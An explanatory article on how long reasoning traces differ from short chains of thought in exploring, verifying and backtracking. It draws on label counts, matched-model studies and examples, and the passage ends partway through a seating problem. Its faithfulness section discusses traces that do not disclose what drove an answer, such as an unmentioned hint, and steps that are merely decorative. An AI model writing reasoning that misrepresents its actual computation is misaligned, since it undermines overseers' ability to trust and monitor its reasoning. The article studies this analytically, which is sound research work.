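# Short chains of thought and long reasoning traces: how they differ in exploring, checking and revising, and whether the difference makes traces faithful

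## What short chains of thought and long reasoning traces are

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A model that writes out some working before it answers can therefore use that working to produce the answer. A *short chain of thought* is step-by-step working that a model writes as part of an ordinary answer, usually along one line of solution. A *long reasoning trace* is the extended text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. It often runs to thousands of tokens, with changes of approach, rechecks and abandoned attempts left in.

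A short chain of thought or a long reasoning trace can help a model get the right answer and still describe poorly how the model computed it. Readers tend to treat both as records of how the model reached its answer, especially long traces, because these look like a person thinking aloud. That resemblance alone doesn't show whether a trace is faithful.

### From prompting to reasoning models

Early attempts to make language models reason trained them on explanations, which required a lot of expensive human annotation. In 2022, researchers including Jason Wei and Takeshi Kojima showed that prompting could achieve much of the same result. With chain-of-thought prompting, a large model that was told to work step by step, or given a few worked examples, wrote out intermediate steps and solved more problems. An early mistake in a chain can carry into every later step, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*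 (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes two responses to this problem. Some researchers added a self-checking stage, while others sampled many chains in parallel and looked for the answer on which the chains agreed.

Long reasoning traces combine three features that researchers developed one at a time, according to *Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025). Researchers first worked on deeper reasoning within ordinary chains, then added reflection through human-designed pipelines, and then added the exploration of alternatives.

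OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to show how much could be gained by moving this work from the prompt into the model. A *reasoning model* has learned, usually through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write a long trace before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI published neither o1's traces nor its training procedure. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of comparable strength whose traces anyone could read. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and training procedure, but not its training data.

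DeepSeek first trained a preliminary version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the output followed a set format, with the reasoning in one marked block and the answer in another. It did not depend on whether the written reasoning matched the computation behind it. As training went on, R1-Zero's responses grew longer and its accuracy rose, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had already written.

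R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on example chains, including R1-Zero outputs that it had filtered and human annotators had corrected. It then ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for not mixing languages, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. It trained the original base model afresh on these and 200,000 other examples, then ran one more round of reinforcement learning. Marjanović and colleagues sensibly warn that R1's humanlike habits may owe a good deal to people choosing and editing the training text, so we can't assume the model simply discovered them.

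Many later models offer both modes. Developers can set the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero, which removes the long trace. A short chain can remain, because text in the style of reasoning may still appear in the answer, according to *Thinking*, a page of Google's cloud documentation. Such a switch gives researchers a *matched pair* to compare, the same model with and without a long trace. A reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same base, such as R1 and DeepSeek-V3, also form a matched pair.

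The strongest models are losing the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's effort setting can be set to "none" on some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept that value. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 thinks only on request; Claude Opus 5 thinks by default, but thinking can be turned off at most effort levels; and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have no off setting. It is therefore easier to cleanly compare the same model with and without reasoning on last year's models than on this year's.

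### One problem worked both ways

Marjanović and colleagues annotate a complete R1 trace for a school arithmetic problem. The problem is about a robe made from blue and white fiber. It needs 2 bolts of the blue and "half that much" of the white, and the task is to find the total number of bolts.

A short chain solves this in three steps. There are 2 blue bolts. There are half as many white bolts, which is 1. The total is 2 + 1 = 3, and the chain stops there.

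R1's trace is a little over 400 words long. About half of it restates the problem, interprets "half that much" as half of the blue fiber, and gets 3. R1 then checks this interpretation three times. The first check begins with "Wait", rereads the phrase, and settles on the blue fiber again. The second looks for another way to interpret the problem but finds no other quantity in the sentence. The third considers whether the white fiber might be half of the *total* and rejects this because of the sentence's grammar. Each check gives 3 again, and after the last one R1 writes that it is confident.

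The last of these readings would give a different answer. If white were half of the total, blue would be the other half, and the robe would take 4 bolts. The model doesn't calculate this. It mentions the reading, correctly rejects it in the next sentence, and writes the same sum, 2 + 1, each time.

After the trace ends, R1 writes the user a numbered solution in three steps, so a single output contains a long trace followed by a short chain of thought. Someone who saw only the solution wouldn't know that the model had raised another reading. The full output shows that it did, but not whether the rereading made any difference to the answer, since the model might have been just as confident in 3 halfway through the trace.

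### The formal contrast

Chen and colleagues put the difference between the two kinds of text into symbols. They treat a chain of thought as a sequence of steps, or "nodes", $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_k$, and define a short chain by three limits:

- The number of steps is small: $k \le B_s$, where $B_s$ is an upper bound for short chains.
- Each step leads only to the next one: $n_i \to n_{i+j}$ holds only for $j = 1$.
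- No step comes up twice: $n_i \ne n_j$ whenever $i \ne j$.

The short solution to the robe problem fits all of them, with $k = 3$.

A long trace relaxes each limit. The bound on steps is much larger, $k \le B_l$ with $B_s \ll B_l$, which Chen and colleagues call deep reasoning. A step may lead to several different continuations, $n_i \to n_{i+j}$ for values of $j$ up to some $m$, which they call extensive exploration. They describe the branches as parallel, but in a single trace the branches come one after another, since the model writes one token at a time. A step may also recur, so that $n_i = n_j$ for some $i < j \le k$. They call this feasible reflection and split it into two parts. In *feedback*, the model evaluates the path so far, $\{n_1, \dots, n_i\}$, and if it finds a fault, it returns to the nearest earlier step that was correct. In *refinement*, it rewrites the next step based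 on that feedback.

This definition gives no values for $B_s$ or $B_l$, so it does not fix where short ends and long begins. Chen and colleagues write that short chains cannot correct their own logic, but this follows from their definition rather than from a measurement. If an ordinary model caught a slip halfway through its answer, the answer would no longer count as a short chain. We can only learn how often ordinary models do this by looking at their output.

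The third relaxation is also easier to meet than its name suggests, because it requires only that the text return to an earlier step, whether or not the return accomplishes anything. R1 states four times that the white fiber is 1 bolt, and those repeats satisfy $n_i = n_j$ just as a return that uncovers a mistake would.

Studies of traces therefore usually label what a passage does. Three labels matter most here:

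- *Exploration* is text that tries out a possible approach or reading without yet committing to it.
- *Verification* is text that checks a result or step already reached.
- *Backtracking* means giving up or correcting an earlier step or approach and taking another.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), lists four habits that researchers have tied to effective reasoning: verification, backtracking, setting sub-goals and working backward from the goal.

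A sample output in Google's cloud documentation, in which Gemini solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0, has all three in a few paragraphs. Gemini first compares factoring with the quadratic formula and completing the square, which is exploration. It then looks for two numbers that multiply to 4 and add to 4. It tries 1 and 4, which add to 5, and moves to 2 and 2, a very small piece of backtracking. That gives x = −2, which it verifies by running the quadratic formula, completing the square and substituting −2 back into the equation. None of these checks changes the answer, but they are better than the ones in the robe trace, because an error in the factoring would probably have shown up in at least one of them, whereas rereading the same phrase in the same way tends to repeat a misreading.

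The sample also shows that a step's label depends on its position. The pass through the quadratic formula counts as verification only because the model already had an answer. If the model had tried the formula first and abandoned it, a labeller would have called it exploration. "Wait" and "Alternatively" often introduce a reconsideration in R1's traces, but they don't determine the label, because what follows can be a new method or another reading of the phrase "half that much".

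### Three meanings of faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how closely the written reasoning matches what produced the answer. Hu and colleagues describe unfaithfulness as a divergence between a model's internal computation and its written chain. That is a fair general description, but researchers test at least three different things they call faithfulness, and a trace can pass one test and fail another.

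*Causal dependence* means that the answer depends on the text of the trace. To test for it, an experimenter can change the line about white fiber from 1 bolt to 2, let the model continue, and see whether the total becomes 4. If the model still answers 3 without mentioning the change, its answer probably did not depend on that line. A related method, *forced answering*, cuts the trace off partway and makes the model answer immediately. If R1 answers 3 at the first "Wait" and at every later point, the text after that "Wait" did not change its answer.

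Another is *agreement with internal state*, which means that the text matches what the model has computed by the time it writes it. To check this, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text. A common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information from those activations, such as the coming answer. Suppose a probe predicted with high confidence that the answer would be 3 while the model was writing that there might be another way to interpret the problem. The sentence would then express a doubt that was not present inside the model, or at least not one that the probe could detect.

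The last is *disclosure*, or whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. Suppose the model normally answers 3, but answers 4 when the prompt says that a teacher got 4. If the trace justifies 4 by taking "half that much" to mean half of the total and doesn't mention the teacher, it omits the cause of the change.

That imaginary trace shows that a trace can be faithful in one sense but not in another. The model might need the written argument to get to 4, in which case the text is faithful in the sense of causal dependence but not in the sense of disclosure. A model could also openly mention the teacher's remark in a trace that has no effect on its answer, because it had fixed the answer before writing the first word. A finding that long traces are "more faithful" or "less faithful" therefore means little unless we know which sense the experiment measured.

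A long trace has more room to mention an influence, and more room for *decorative steps*, passages that read as reasoning but have almost no measured effect on the answer.

### The trace, the summary and the answer

As of late 2026, the text that commercial models show under a heading like "thinking" is usually a summary rather than the full trace. The *full trace* is what the model itself wrote before answering. A *summary* is a shorter text made from the trace for people to read. The *final answer* is what the model addresses to the user, and it may also contain a short chain of thought.

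OpenAI states in its November 2026 documentation, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers get only the answer unless they request a summary of the reasoning. The hidden reasoning may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and OpenAI bills for all of them. OpenAI gives the example of a request for the capital of France. The summary contains several sentences about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer is one sentence naming Paris.

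Anthropic's rules, also as of November 2026, are much the same. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. On its recent models, the thinking field is empty unless the developer opts in to a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic may also refuse requests that try to get the reasoning repeated in the answer. It says the summaries are meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI's service drops stored reasoning when a conversation moves to certain other models or users, and in explaining why, OpenAI mentions safeguards against distillation (training another model to imitate a stronger one's output).

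According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a September 2026 guide covering models up to Gemini 3.8, Google returns only the final output by default and provides summaries of the reasoning on request. Google's terminology is sometimes loose. In its cloud documentation, it promises a view of the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio but later describes the content there as summarized. In 2025, Marjanović and colleagues could still count Gemini 2.5 among the models with accessible reasoning chains.

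A summary may be good enough for a user who wants to know roughly how the model approached a task, but it is weak evidence about the trace. In a sample from Anthropic's guide, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking text names the method, gives three lines of division and states the result, with no checks. The model may not have made any, or the summarizer may have left them out. Disclosure is hard to judge for the same reason, since the summarizer could have omitted a mention of the teacher's remark. Summaries can't be used to test causal dependence, because the reasoning model never receives them, so editing one can't change what the model does next.

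Researchers outside these companies who want to count rechecks or cut a trace in the middle therefore need models that show the whole text. Marjanović and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss as such models. They found that Qwen3's reasoning was similar to R1's but gpt-oss's was very different, so results from R1 may not apply to models whose traces only the developer can read.

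## How often each kind of text explores and checks

Researchers can give both members of a matched pair the same problems, label each sentence of the responses by what it does, and count the tokens under each label. On olympiad-level mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B writes about 58 times as much exploratory text and about 15 times as much verification with its thinking mode on as with it off. The ratios come from token counts in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

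### What the labels count

The labels come from research on people. In the 1980s the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of videotape of people thinking aloud over mathematics problems, and divided their work into "episodes" such as planning and verifying. Li and colleagues apply a version of this scheme to language models, under the name ThinkARM. Each sentence gets one of eight labels:

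- *Read* restates the problem.
- *Analyze* draws an inference or recalls relevant theory, without calculating.
- *Plan* announces the next step.
- *Implement* carries out a calculation or another concrete step.
- *Explore* suggests an idea tentatively, as in "maybe we can try".
- *Verify* judges whether a result or method is right.
- *Monitor* is a short remark with no content of its own, such as "hmm".
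- *Answer* states an answer to the problem.

The 100 problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and had the same spread of topics. Fifteen models each solved every problem, which gave 1,500 responses and 410,991 sentences. People labelled all the responses to nine of the problems. Four language models then labelled the same sentences using the same guidebook, and GPT-5 came closest to the human labels, matching about 86% of them. GPT-5 then labelled the remaining responses. For each sentence, it was given the earlier sentences and their labels, and it had to justify its choice.

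Under the guidebook's rules, a sentence counts as exploration only if the sentence itself is tentative. If a model writes that it might try small cases and then works through six of them, the suggestion is labeled *Explore* and the six calculations are usually labeled *Implement*, so the count understates how much text goes into trial approaches. The rule for verification is looser, since "Let's double-check" counts as *Verify* whether or not a real check follows.

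Backtracking has no label. When a model abandons an approach, it may write "wait", a sentence saying that something is wrong, and a new plan, and each of these gets its own separate label.

### One model with thinking on and off

The table gives average tokens per response, with each label's share of the text in brackets. For the reasoning models, the counts include the trace and the answer after it.

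| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12,931 | 2,649 | 9,250 | 690 |
| Explore | 1,495 (11.6%) | 26 (1.0%) | 852 (9.2%) | 18 (2.6%) |
| Verify | 1,363 (10.5%) | 91 (3.4%) | 940 (10.2%) | 33 (4.8%) |
| Analyze | 3,308 (25.6%) | 345 (13.0%) | 2,844 (30.8%) | 156 (22.7%) |
| Implement | 4,767 (36.9%) | 1,742 (65.8%) | 3,363 (36.4%) | 281 (40.8%) |
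| Monitor | 227 (1.8%) | 8 (0.3%) | 142 (1.5%) | 5 (0.8%) |

A model can produce more exploration by writing more text, or by giving exploration a larger share of the text. Since the number of exploratory tokens is length times share, the ratio between the two modes splits into the same two factors:

$$\text{exploration: } \frac{1495}{26} \approx 58 \approx 4.9 \times 11.9 \qquad \text{verification: } \frac{1363}{91} \approx 15 \approx 4.9 \times 3.1$$

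Qwen3's total output was 4.9 times as long in thinking mode. If every kind of text had grown by that factor, exploration would have risen from 26 tokens to about 127, and verification would have reached about 444. Instead, exploration rose to 1,495 tokens and verification to 1,363. Exploration therefore grew more because it took up a larger share of the text than because the text was longer, while greater length explains more of the growth in verification.

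Even so, exploration and verification make up only about 27% of the 10,282 tokens that thinking mode adds per response. Analysis and implementation make up 58%. Given how the labels work, some of that 58% must belong to trial approaches or checks, but the counts don't show how much.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ in the same direction. R1's text is 13 times as long as GPT-4o's, with 47 times as much exploration and 28 times as much verification. This comparison is looser because the two models come from different companies.

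ThinkARM also includes more closely related pairs. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning writes 1,151 tokens of exploration per problem and the ordinary Phi-4 writes 3, a ratio of nearly 400. The verification ratio for that pair is about 16, very near Qwen3's. Exploration ratios vary this widely because the ordinary models explore so little that a difference of a few tokens can change the ratio greatly. Shares of the text vary less. In the seven reasoning models with visible traces, exploration makes up 9% to 14% of the text and verification 9% to 12%. In the five ordinary models, exploration makes up 0.2% to 2.6% and verification 3% to 5%.

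Three of the seven are *distilled models*, trained to imitate R1's traces. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion, yet exploring makes up 13.2% of its text, compared with 9.2% of R1's, and it also verifies slightly more. A small model can evidently learn to write like this without matching its teacher's ability, so a high percentage is little evidence that the exploring or checking is good.

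### Whether the annotator could be the source of the small shares

GPT-5 disagrees with people on 14% of sentences, so it can't measure a share of 1% very precisely. Li and colleagues publish a table of which labels it confused, which can be used to estimate how much these disagreements affect the measured shares.

GPT-5 labelled 86 of 2,666 *Implement* sentences and 67 of 1,407 *Analyze* sentences as *Verify*. If it made such errors at the same rates on Qwen3's answers with thinking off, it would report about 3% verification even if those answers contained none. The published figure is 3.4%. For exploration, errors alone would produce about 0.6%, and the published figure is 1.0%. On this estimate, nearly all the verification and more than half the exploration that ThinkARM finds in these answers could be mislabelled sentences.

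That is probably too pessimistic. The human-labelled sentences come mostly from long traces, where GPT-5 made more mistakes than on ordinary answers. In a separate run on easy problems, GPT-5 also found no exploration or verification in Qwen3's thinking-off answers, which could not have happened if it mislabelled 3% of sentences in every kind of text. But there is little human-labelled text from ordinary models to test GPT-5 on. Li and colleagues give the size of the human-labelled set as 7,067 sentences, while their table adds up to 7,799. The reported accuracies are consistent with 7,067 sentences coming from reasoning models and 732 from ordinary ones. If 1% of those 732 were exploratory, that would be about seven sentences.

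False positives make the ordinary answers look more exploratory than they are, so correcting for them would raise the ratios of 58 and 15. False positives affect the long traces much less. On the human-labelled set, GPT-5 identified 1,249 verification sentences, 9% more than the 1,148 that people identified.

The choice of annotator also matters more than the overall agreement suggests. GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators almost as often as GPT-5 did (86.1% of sentences against 86.3%), but it labeled only 855 sentences in the same text as verification. If Li and colleagues had used GPT-4.1, their verification totals might have been about a third lower. A discrepancy of that size is a serious problem when comparing two reasoning models whose shares are 9% and 12%, but a minor one when the difference is fifteenfold.

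### Length without exploration, and exploration without length

Perhaps any model that writes at length ends up exploring. ThinkARM includes a few cases that speak against this.

Li and colleagues looked at three methods that train reasoning models to be briefer, and compared the results with the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. One method, L1, uses reinforcement learning to keep a trace within a requested length. The L1 model's responses averaged 2,437 tokens, slightly shorter than Qwen3-32B's with thinking off. Exploration still made up 15.1% of these responses and verification 7.0%, compared with 1.0% and 3.4% for Qwen3-32B. The L1 model therefore wrote 14 times as much exploration as Qwen3-32B and not quite twice as much verification. This comparison is rough because the L1 model is much smaller and was trained differently.

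Methods for shortening a reasoning trace can change its mix of exploration and verification in quite different ways. The baseline distilled model writes 9,897 tokens, of which 11.4% is verification. L1 cut the verification share by more than a third and slightly raised the exploration share. Arora and Zanette's method shortened the text to 5,312 tokens and lowered verification only to 9.9%, but exploration fell to 8.8%.

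Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) found the same with newer methods in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*. They applied ThinkARM's labels to traces for the 30 competition problems in AIME 2025. L1 and two other methods that reward or select for brevity substantially changed the share of text under each label. Their own method, which trains a model only to predict how confident it is in its current answer, cut average token use by 10% to 19%, depending on the model, and left those shares largely unchanged.

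The visible text of some reasoning models contains little exploration. For OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Li and colleagues could label only the final answers, because the companies hide the traces. Exploration makes up 0.7% of o1-mini's visible text and 1.0% of o3-mini's, and verification makes up 4.3% and 4.7%, all within the range for ordinary models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers run to 2,290 tokens, about as long as L1's whole responses, but only 0.4% of that text is exploration. Verification makes up 6.8%, slightly more than in any ordinary model.

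A reader who sees only o3-mini's answer therefore gets something very like a short chain of thought.

### Easy problems

Li and colleagues repeated the labelling on 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the robe problem. They used two reasoning models and two ordinary ones.

Exploration fell in both reasoning models, from 11.6% to 3.5% of the text in Qwen3 with thinking on and from 9.2% to 6.9% in R1. It disappeared in the two ordinary models. This makes sense, since a problem with one obvious method leaves little to explore.

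Verification was less predictable. It took up 56% of Qwen3's text with thinking on and none with thinking off. R1's share was 8%, slightly less than on the olympiad problems. By these labels, then, very heavy checking of easy sums is a feature of Qwen3 and not of long traces generally. R1 did go over one phrase three times in the robe trace, but rereading the question can count as *Read*, and R1's share of *Read* sentences on these problems was 22%, up from 3% on the harder set.

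Grade-school problems also seem the least likely to benefit from checking, because the first answer is usually right. Qwen3's verification share of 56% may reflect careful checking, or just that little else is left to write once the problem is solved, and we can't tell which from the label.

### Where in the trace the exploring and checking happen

Exploration comes mostly early in a long trace, calculation peaks in the middle, and verification rises steadily towards the end. Li and colleagues found this by dividing every trace into 25 equal stretches and averaging over the reasoning models. The steady rise in verification means that the models check intermediate results as well as the final one.

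They also looked for sequences of labels that set reasoning traces apart from ordinary answers, using a measure called mutual information:

$$I(X;G)=\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}}\sum_{g} p(x,g)\,\log\frac{p(x,g)}{p(x)\,p(g)}$$

Here $X$ records whether a sequence occurs anywhere in a text, and $G$ records which group the text comes from. The measure is zero if the sequence is equally common in both groups, and it grows as the sequence better distinguishes them. *Explore* followed by *Monitor* scored highest, at 0.25, and the reverse order came second, at 0.24. In a trace, these sequences appear as a tentative idea, then a "hmm" or "wait", then another idea. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models loop between exploring and evaluating, while ordinary answers proceed towards the calculation.

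The loops are real, but the scores add less evidence than they appear to. All ten of the highest-scoring sequences include *Explore*, and any sequence that includes it will separate the two groups because ordinary answers contain almost no exploration. The measure also records only whether a sequence occurs at least once, and a text of 12,000 tokens has many more chances to contain it than one of 700.

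### Whether more exploring goes with right answers

Long traces that explore more tend to be wrong more often. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models to estimate how each feature of a trace raises or lowers the odds of a right answer. The features included the trace's length, the share of each label, and counts of every possible step from one label to the next.

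The exploration share had the largest coefficient in absolute value, −0.54. With everything else equal, a trace whose exploration share was one standard deviation above average had about 0.58 times the odds of a right answer. Total length also had a negative coefficient. The coefficients were positive for the share of verification (+0.21) and for steps from exploring to monitoring (+0.41) or back to analysis (+0.31), but negative for going straight from exploring to an answer (−0.41).

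The obvious explanation is that harder problems make a model both explore more and fail more often. The regression has no term for the problem, so the −0.54 is not evidence that exploring does harm.

Li and colleagues interpret the transitions between labels as showing that good traces take stock after a tentative idea, while bad ones rush ahead. This fits most of the coefficients. But a transition from exploring to verifying also counted against a trace (−0.45), which they explain as checking an idea before it has properly formed. With more than 70 overlapping features and 500 traces, some coefficients will be large by chance, so explanations fitted to each one afterwards deserve little weight. They call the analysis a diagnostic case study, which seems right.

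### Other subjects

Everything so far concerns mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check. Even within mathematics the amount of checking depends on the topic. When Li and colleagues broke their labels down by field, verification ranged from 11% in applied mathematics to 20% in geometry. (These shares aren't comparable with the ones by model, since *Monitor* takes 5% to 13% here and at most about 3% for any single model.)

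*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering six models on 8,262 problems in logic, graduate-level science, hard mathematics, instruction following and other areas. The main result comes from two matched pairs: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an *instruction-tuned model* trained to answer directly.

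Kim and colleagues think that reasoning models work by simulating a conversation among several points of view, and their labels reflect this theory. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours across each full text. A *perspective shift* is a move to a different idea, assumption or approach, which is close to exploration. A *conflict of perspectives* is a disagreement or correction, such as "Wait, that can't be right", and is the closest of the four to backtracking. The other two are asking a question and then answering it, and reconciling two views. The counts don't depend on the theory, since R1 could change approach more often than V3 without simulating anything like a conversation.

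In one example, an organic chemistry problem, R1 corrects itself partway through ("But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene") and considers other ways the reaction might go. V3 works straight through the same problem and gives the incorrect answer 8 as "a reasonable estimate".

For the statistics, a text counted as showing a behaviour only if it did so more than once. Kim and colleagues then estimated

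$$Y_{ij} = \beta_{m} + \gamma \log(\text{length}_{ij}) + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if text $j$ on problem $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\mu_i$ absorbs whatever is special about a problem, so the models compete only on the same questions, and $\gamma$ adjusts for length in words. What remains is $\beta_m$, the difference between one model and another.

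After both adjustments, the share of texts with perspective shifts was about 21 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3 (95% confidence interval 19.7 to 23.0). The gap was 35 points for questions with answers and 19 for reconciliation. QwQ-32B differed more from its counterpart, by 38 points on perspective shifts and 29 on conflicts. Kim and colleagues do not list conflicts, the study's closest measure of backtracking, among R1's significant increases.

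The behaviours were also more common on harder problems. R1 showed many of them on graduate-level science and very few when evaluating simple true-or-false expressions. ThinkARM likewise found less exploration on grade-school sums.

### Whether the length control works

A difference in length alone could produce a large gap in this kind of measure. In ThinkARM's data, QwQ-32B writes about 18 times as much as Qwen2.5-32B. If perspective shifts occurred at random, at the same rate per word in both models, and the short texts averaged 0.2 shifts, about 2% of the short texts would contain more than one. The long texts would average 3.6 shifts, and 87% of them would contain more than one. The raw percentages are therefore nearly useless, and the result depends on the adjustment for length.

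The adjustment works well if the two groups overlap in length, with plenty of long V3 answers and short R1 traces to compare. If they barely overlap, the regression estimates how V3 would behave at lengths its answers almost never reach by extending a straight line in the logarithm of length. In the example above, the chance of seeing two or more shifts follows an S-shaped curve, which a straight line fits badly, so some of the 21 points could come from that misfit.

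Kim and colleagues plot the lengths as smoothed curves, which makes the overlap hard to judge. It is probably larger than on olympiad problems, since many of their questions are easy and reasoning models tend to write less on those. Repeating the comparison within narrow bands of length, or measuring shifts per thousand words, would help.

Considering another approach makes a text longer, so controlling for length may also remove some of the difference the study was meant to measure. The real gap could be larger than 21 points.

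ThinkARM's shares partly avoid this problem, because a share doesn't grow just because the text is longer. They point in the same direction, as does the text from L1, which is short but exploratory. Given this evidence, I would be surprised if length explained the whole difference, but the 21-point figure is much less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

The judge seems adequate for the purpose. Its counts correlated with a human rater's at 0.74 for perspective shifts and 0.86 for conflicts, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also changed a model's activations and trained small models to see whether conversational text improves accuracy, which is a separate question from how often it occurs.

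### Counting words, and other ways of labelling

Searching traces for words such as "wait" takes less work, but such words don't determine the label. ThinkARM's guidebook puts a bare "Wait." under *Monitor*, "Wait, the problem says" under *Read* and "Wait, but maybe" under *Explore*, so counting the word combines all three.

Models also differ in how often they write "Wait". Hosseini and colleagues report that Gemma-4-E2B, a small open-weight model that Google released in 2026, writes it about four times per trace, while the other three model families they tested write it more than 20 times. One of those three, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrote shorter traces than Gemma on AIME 2025. Gemma may reconsider less often than the others, or it may just use other words when it does.

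Labels that follow meaning avoid this problem, but they depend heavily on the instructions. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, an earlier study of R1 on school-leaving mathematics questions, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people label 3,087 sentences and then had GPT-4.1 do the same. GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 60% of sentences without a guidebook and on 68% with a guidebook and examples. On a test portion of the data it reached 80%, but it labelled 28% of the sentences there as verification, compared with 20% in the human labels. The same model found too little verification in the ThinkARM set. Verification shares from different studies therefore can't safely be compared, even when the same annotator produced them.

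The human labels in that study are useful because counts based on them don't depend on a language model's classifications. In the test portion, people labeled about a fifth of R1's sentences as verification and about 7% as exploration, which supports the view that long traces contain a substantial amount of both.

Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues, working at the same time as the ThinkARM group, divided reasoning into 28 elements, which capture more local detail than ThinkARM's eight labels.

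Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) measured backtracking directly in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They had GPT-5.4 split traces into steps and sort the steps into eight types, including backtracking, which meant explicitly abandoning a failing line of reasoning for another. They compared a 15-billion-parameter open-weight model before and after reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. Backtracking rose from 5.6% to 6.4% of steps, and verification from 5.3% to 8.1%. The number of steps stayed about the same while the text became roughly a third shorter, so the trained model checked more often in fewer words. The starting model had already learned from examples of explicit reasoning and also wrote long traces, so there is no short-chain figure to compare these percentages with.

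## How many of the alternatives in a long trace are new

ThinkARM counts a sentence as exploration whether it suggests an idea for the first time or the fifth, so its totals don't show whether a trace tried five approaches or returned to the same one five times. To examine this in DeepSeek-R1, Marjanović and colleagues divided its traces into units longer than a sentence. They found that new approaches were most common early in a trace, and that the shorter units later on typically reconsidered earlier ideas or abandoned a new one before it produced a result.

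### Cycles of reconsideration

The 400 traces came from four tasks, with 100 from each: mathematics, answering questions from a supplied text that might be misleading, interpreting sentences that people find confusing, and responding to harmful requests. GPT-4o marked the stages of each trace, using rules and examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers inspected the results. The traces had a consistent structure:

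- In the *problem definition*, R1 restates the task and says what it needs to find.
- In the *bloom cycle*, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first answer.
- In each *reconstruction cycle*, it reconsiders something from the bloom cycle and may reach another answer.
- In the *final decision*, it expresses confidence and settles on an answer.

The robe trace has one bloom cycle, which gives 3, and then three reconstruction cycles that give 3 again.

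Problem definitions were about equally long in all four tasks, and most of the difference in length between tasks came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to shrink. In the mathematics traces, however, a longer cycle appeared roughly every five cycles. This pattern is an average over many traces, and individual traces don't follow a regular rhythm.

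Marjanović and colleagues then read the reconstruction cycles closely and distinguished three kinds. In a *re-bloom*, R1 sets the problem up in a new way and follows that approach to an answer. In *rumination*, R1 briefly returns to a reading or method it has already examined. In an *abandonment*, R1 starts on something new and soon drops it. These descriptions come from reading examples, so they don't establish the percentage of cycles of each kind.

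R1 also often writes that it is confident about a point and then re-examines it. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that these statements don't reflect how likely the model is to stop reasoning. This observation is qualitative, but it is a reason to doubt that "I'm confident now" is evidence of anything about the model's state.

Not every reasoning model writes in cycles. In a later, preliminary comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition-style school problems, Qwen3 divided its text among the stages much as R1 did, with most of it in reconstruction, although its traces were longer than R1's and its bloom cycles took up a larger share. The traces of gpt-oss-120b were much shorter and lacked the repeated checks and alternative attempts. On a problem that asks for the sum of three values of a function, Qwen3 finds the answer, 14/3, and then rechecks its substitutions and signs, while gpt-oss-120b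 computes the three values, adds them and stops. It may behave differently on harder problems, since Hosseini and colleagues found that the smaller gpt-oss-20b frequently used "Wait".

### A problem with three answers

One MATH-500 problem asks how many ways eight people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. Seatings that differ only by rotation count as the same. R1 begins correctly by treating the three friends as one block. The block and the other five people make six units, which can go around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block. The answer is 120 × 6 = 720.

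R1 then keeps going for at least 20 cycles. Marjanović and colleagues print parts of these:

| Cycle | What R1 does | Result | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | Treats the three friends as a block | 720 | Bloom |
| 2 | Fixes Pierre's seat and arranges the others | 240 | Re-bloom |
| 13 | Tries fixing different people's seats | 240 | Rumination |
| 18 | Starts on a general formula and drops it | None | Abandonment |
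| 20 | Fixes Pierre's seat, with Rosa and Thomas on either side | 480 | Re-bloom |

Fixing Pierre's seat is a valid method that confirms the first answer when done correctly. If Pierre sits between his friends, there are 2 × 5! = 240 seatings. If he sits at either end of the group, there are 2 × 2 × 5! = 480, for a total of 720. R1 produces both 240 and 480, 18 cycles apart, but presents each as an alternative answer to the whole problem.

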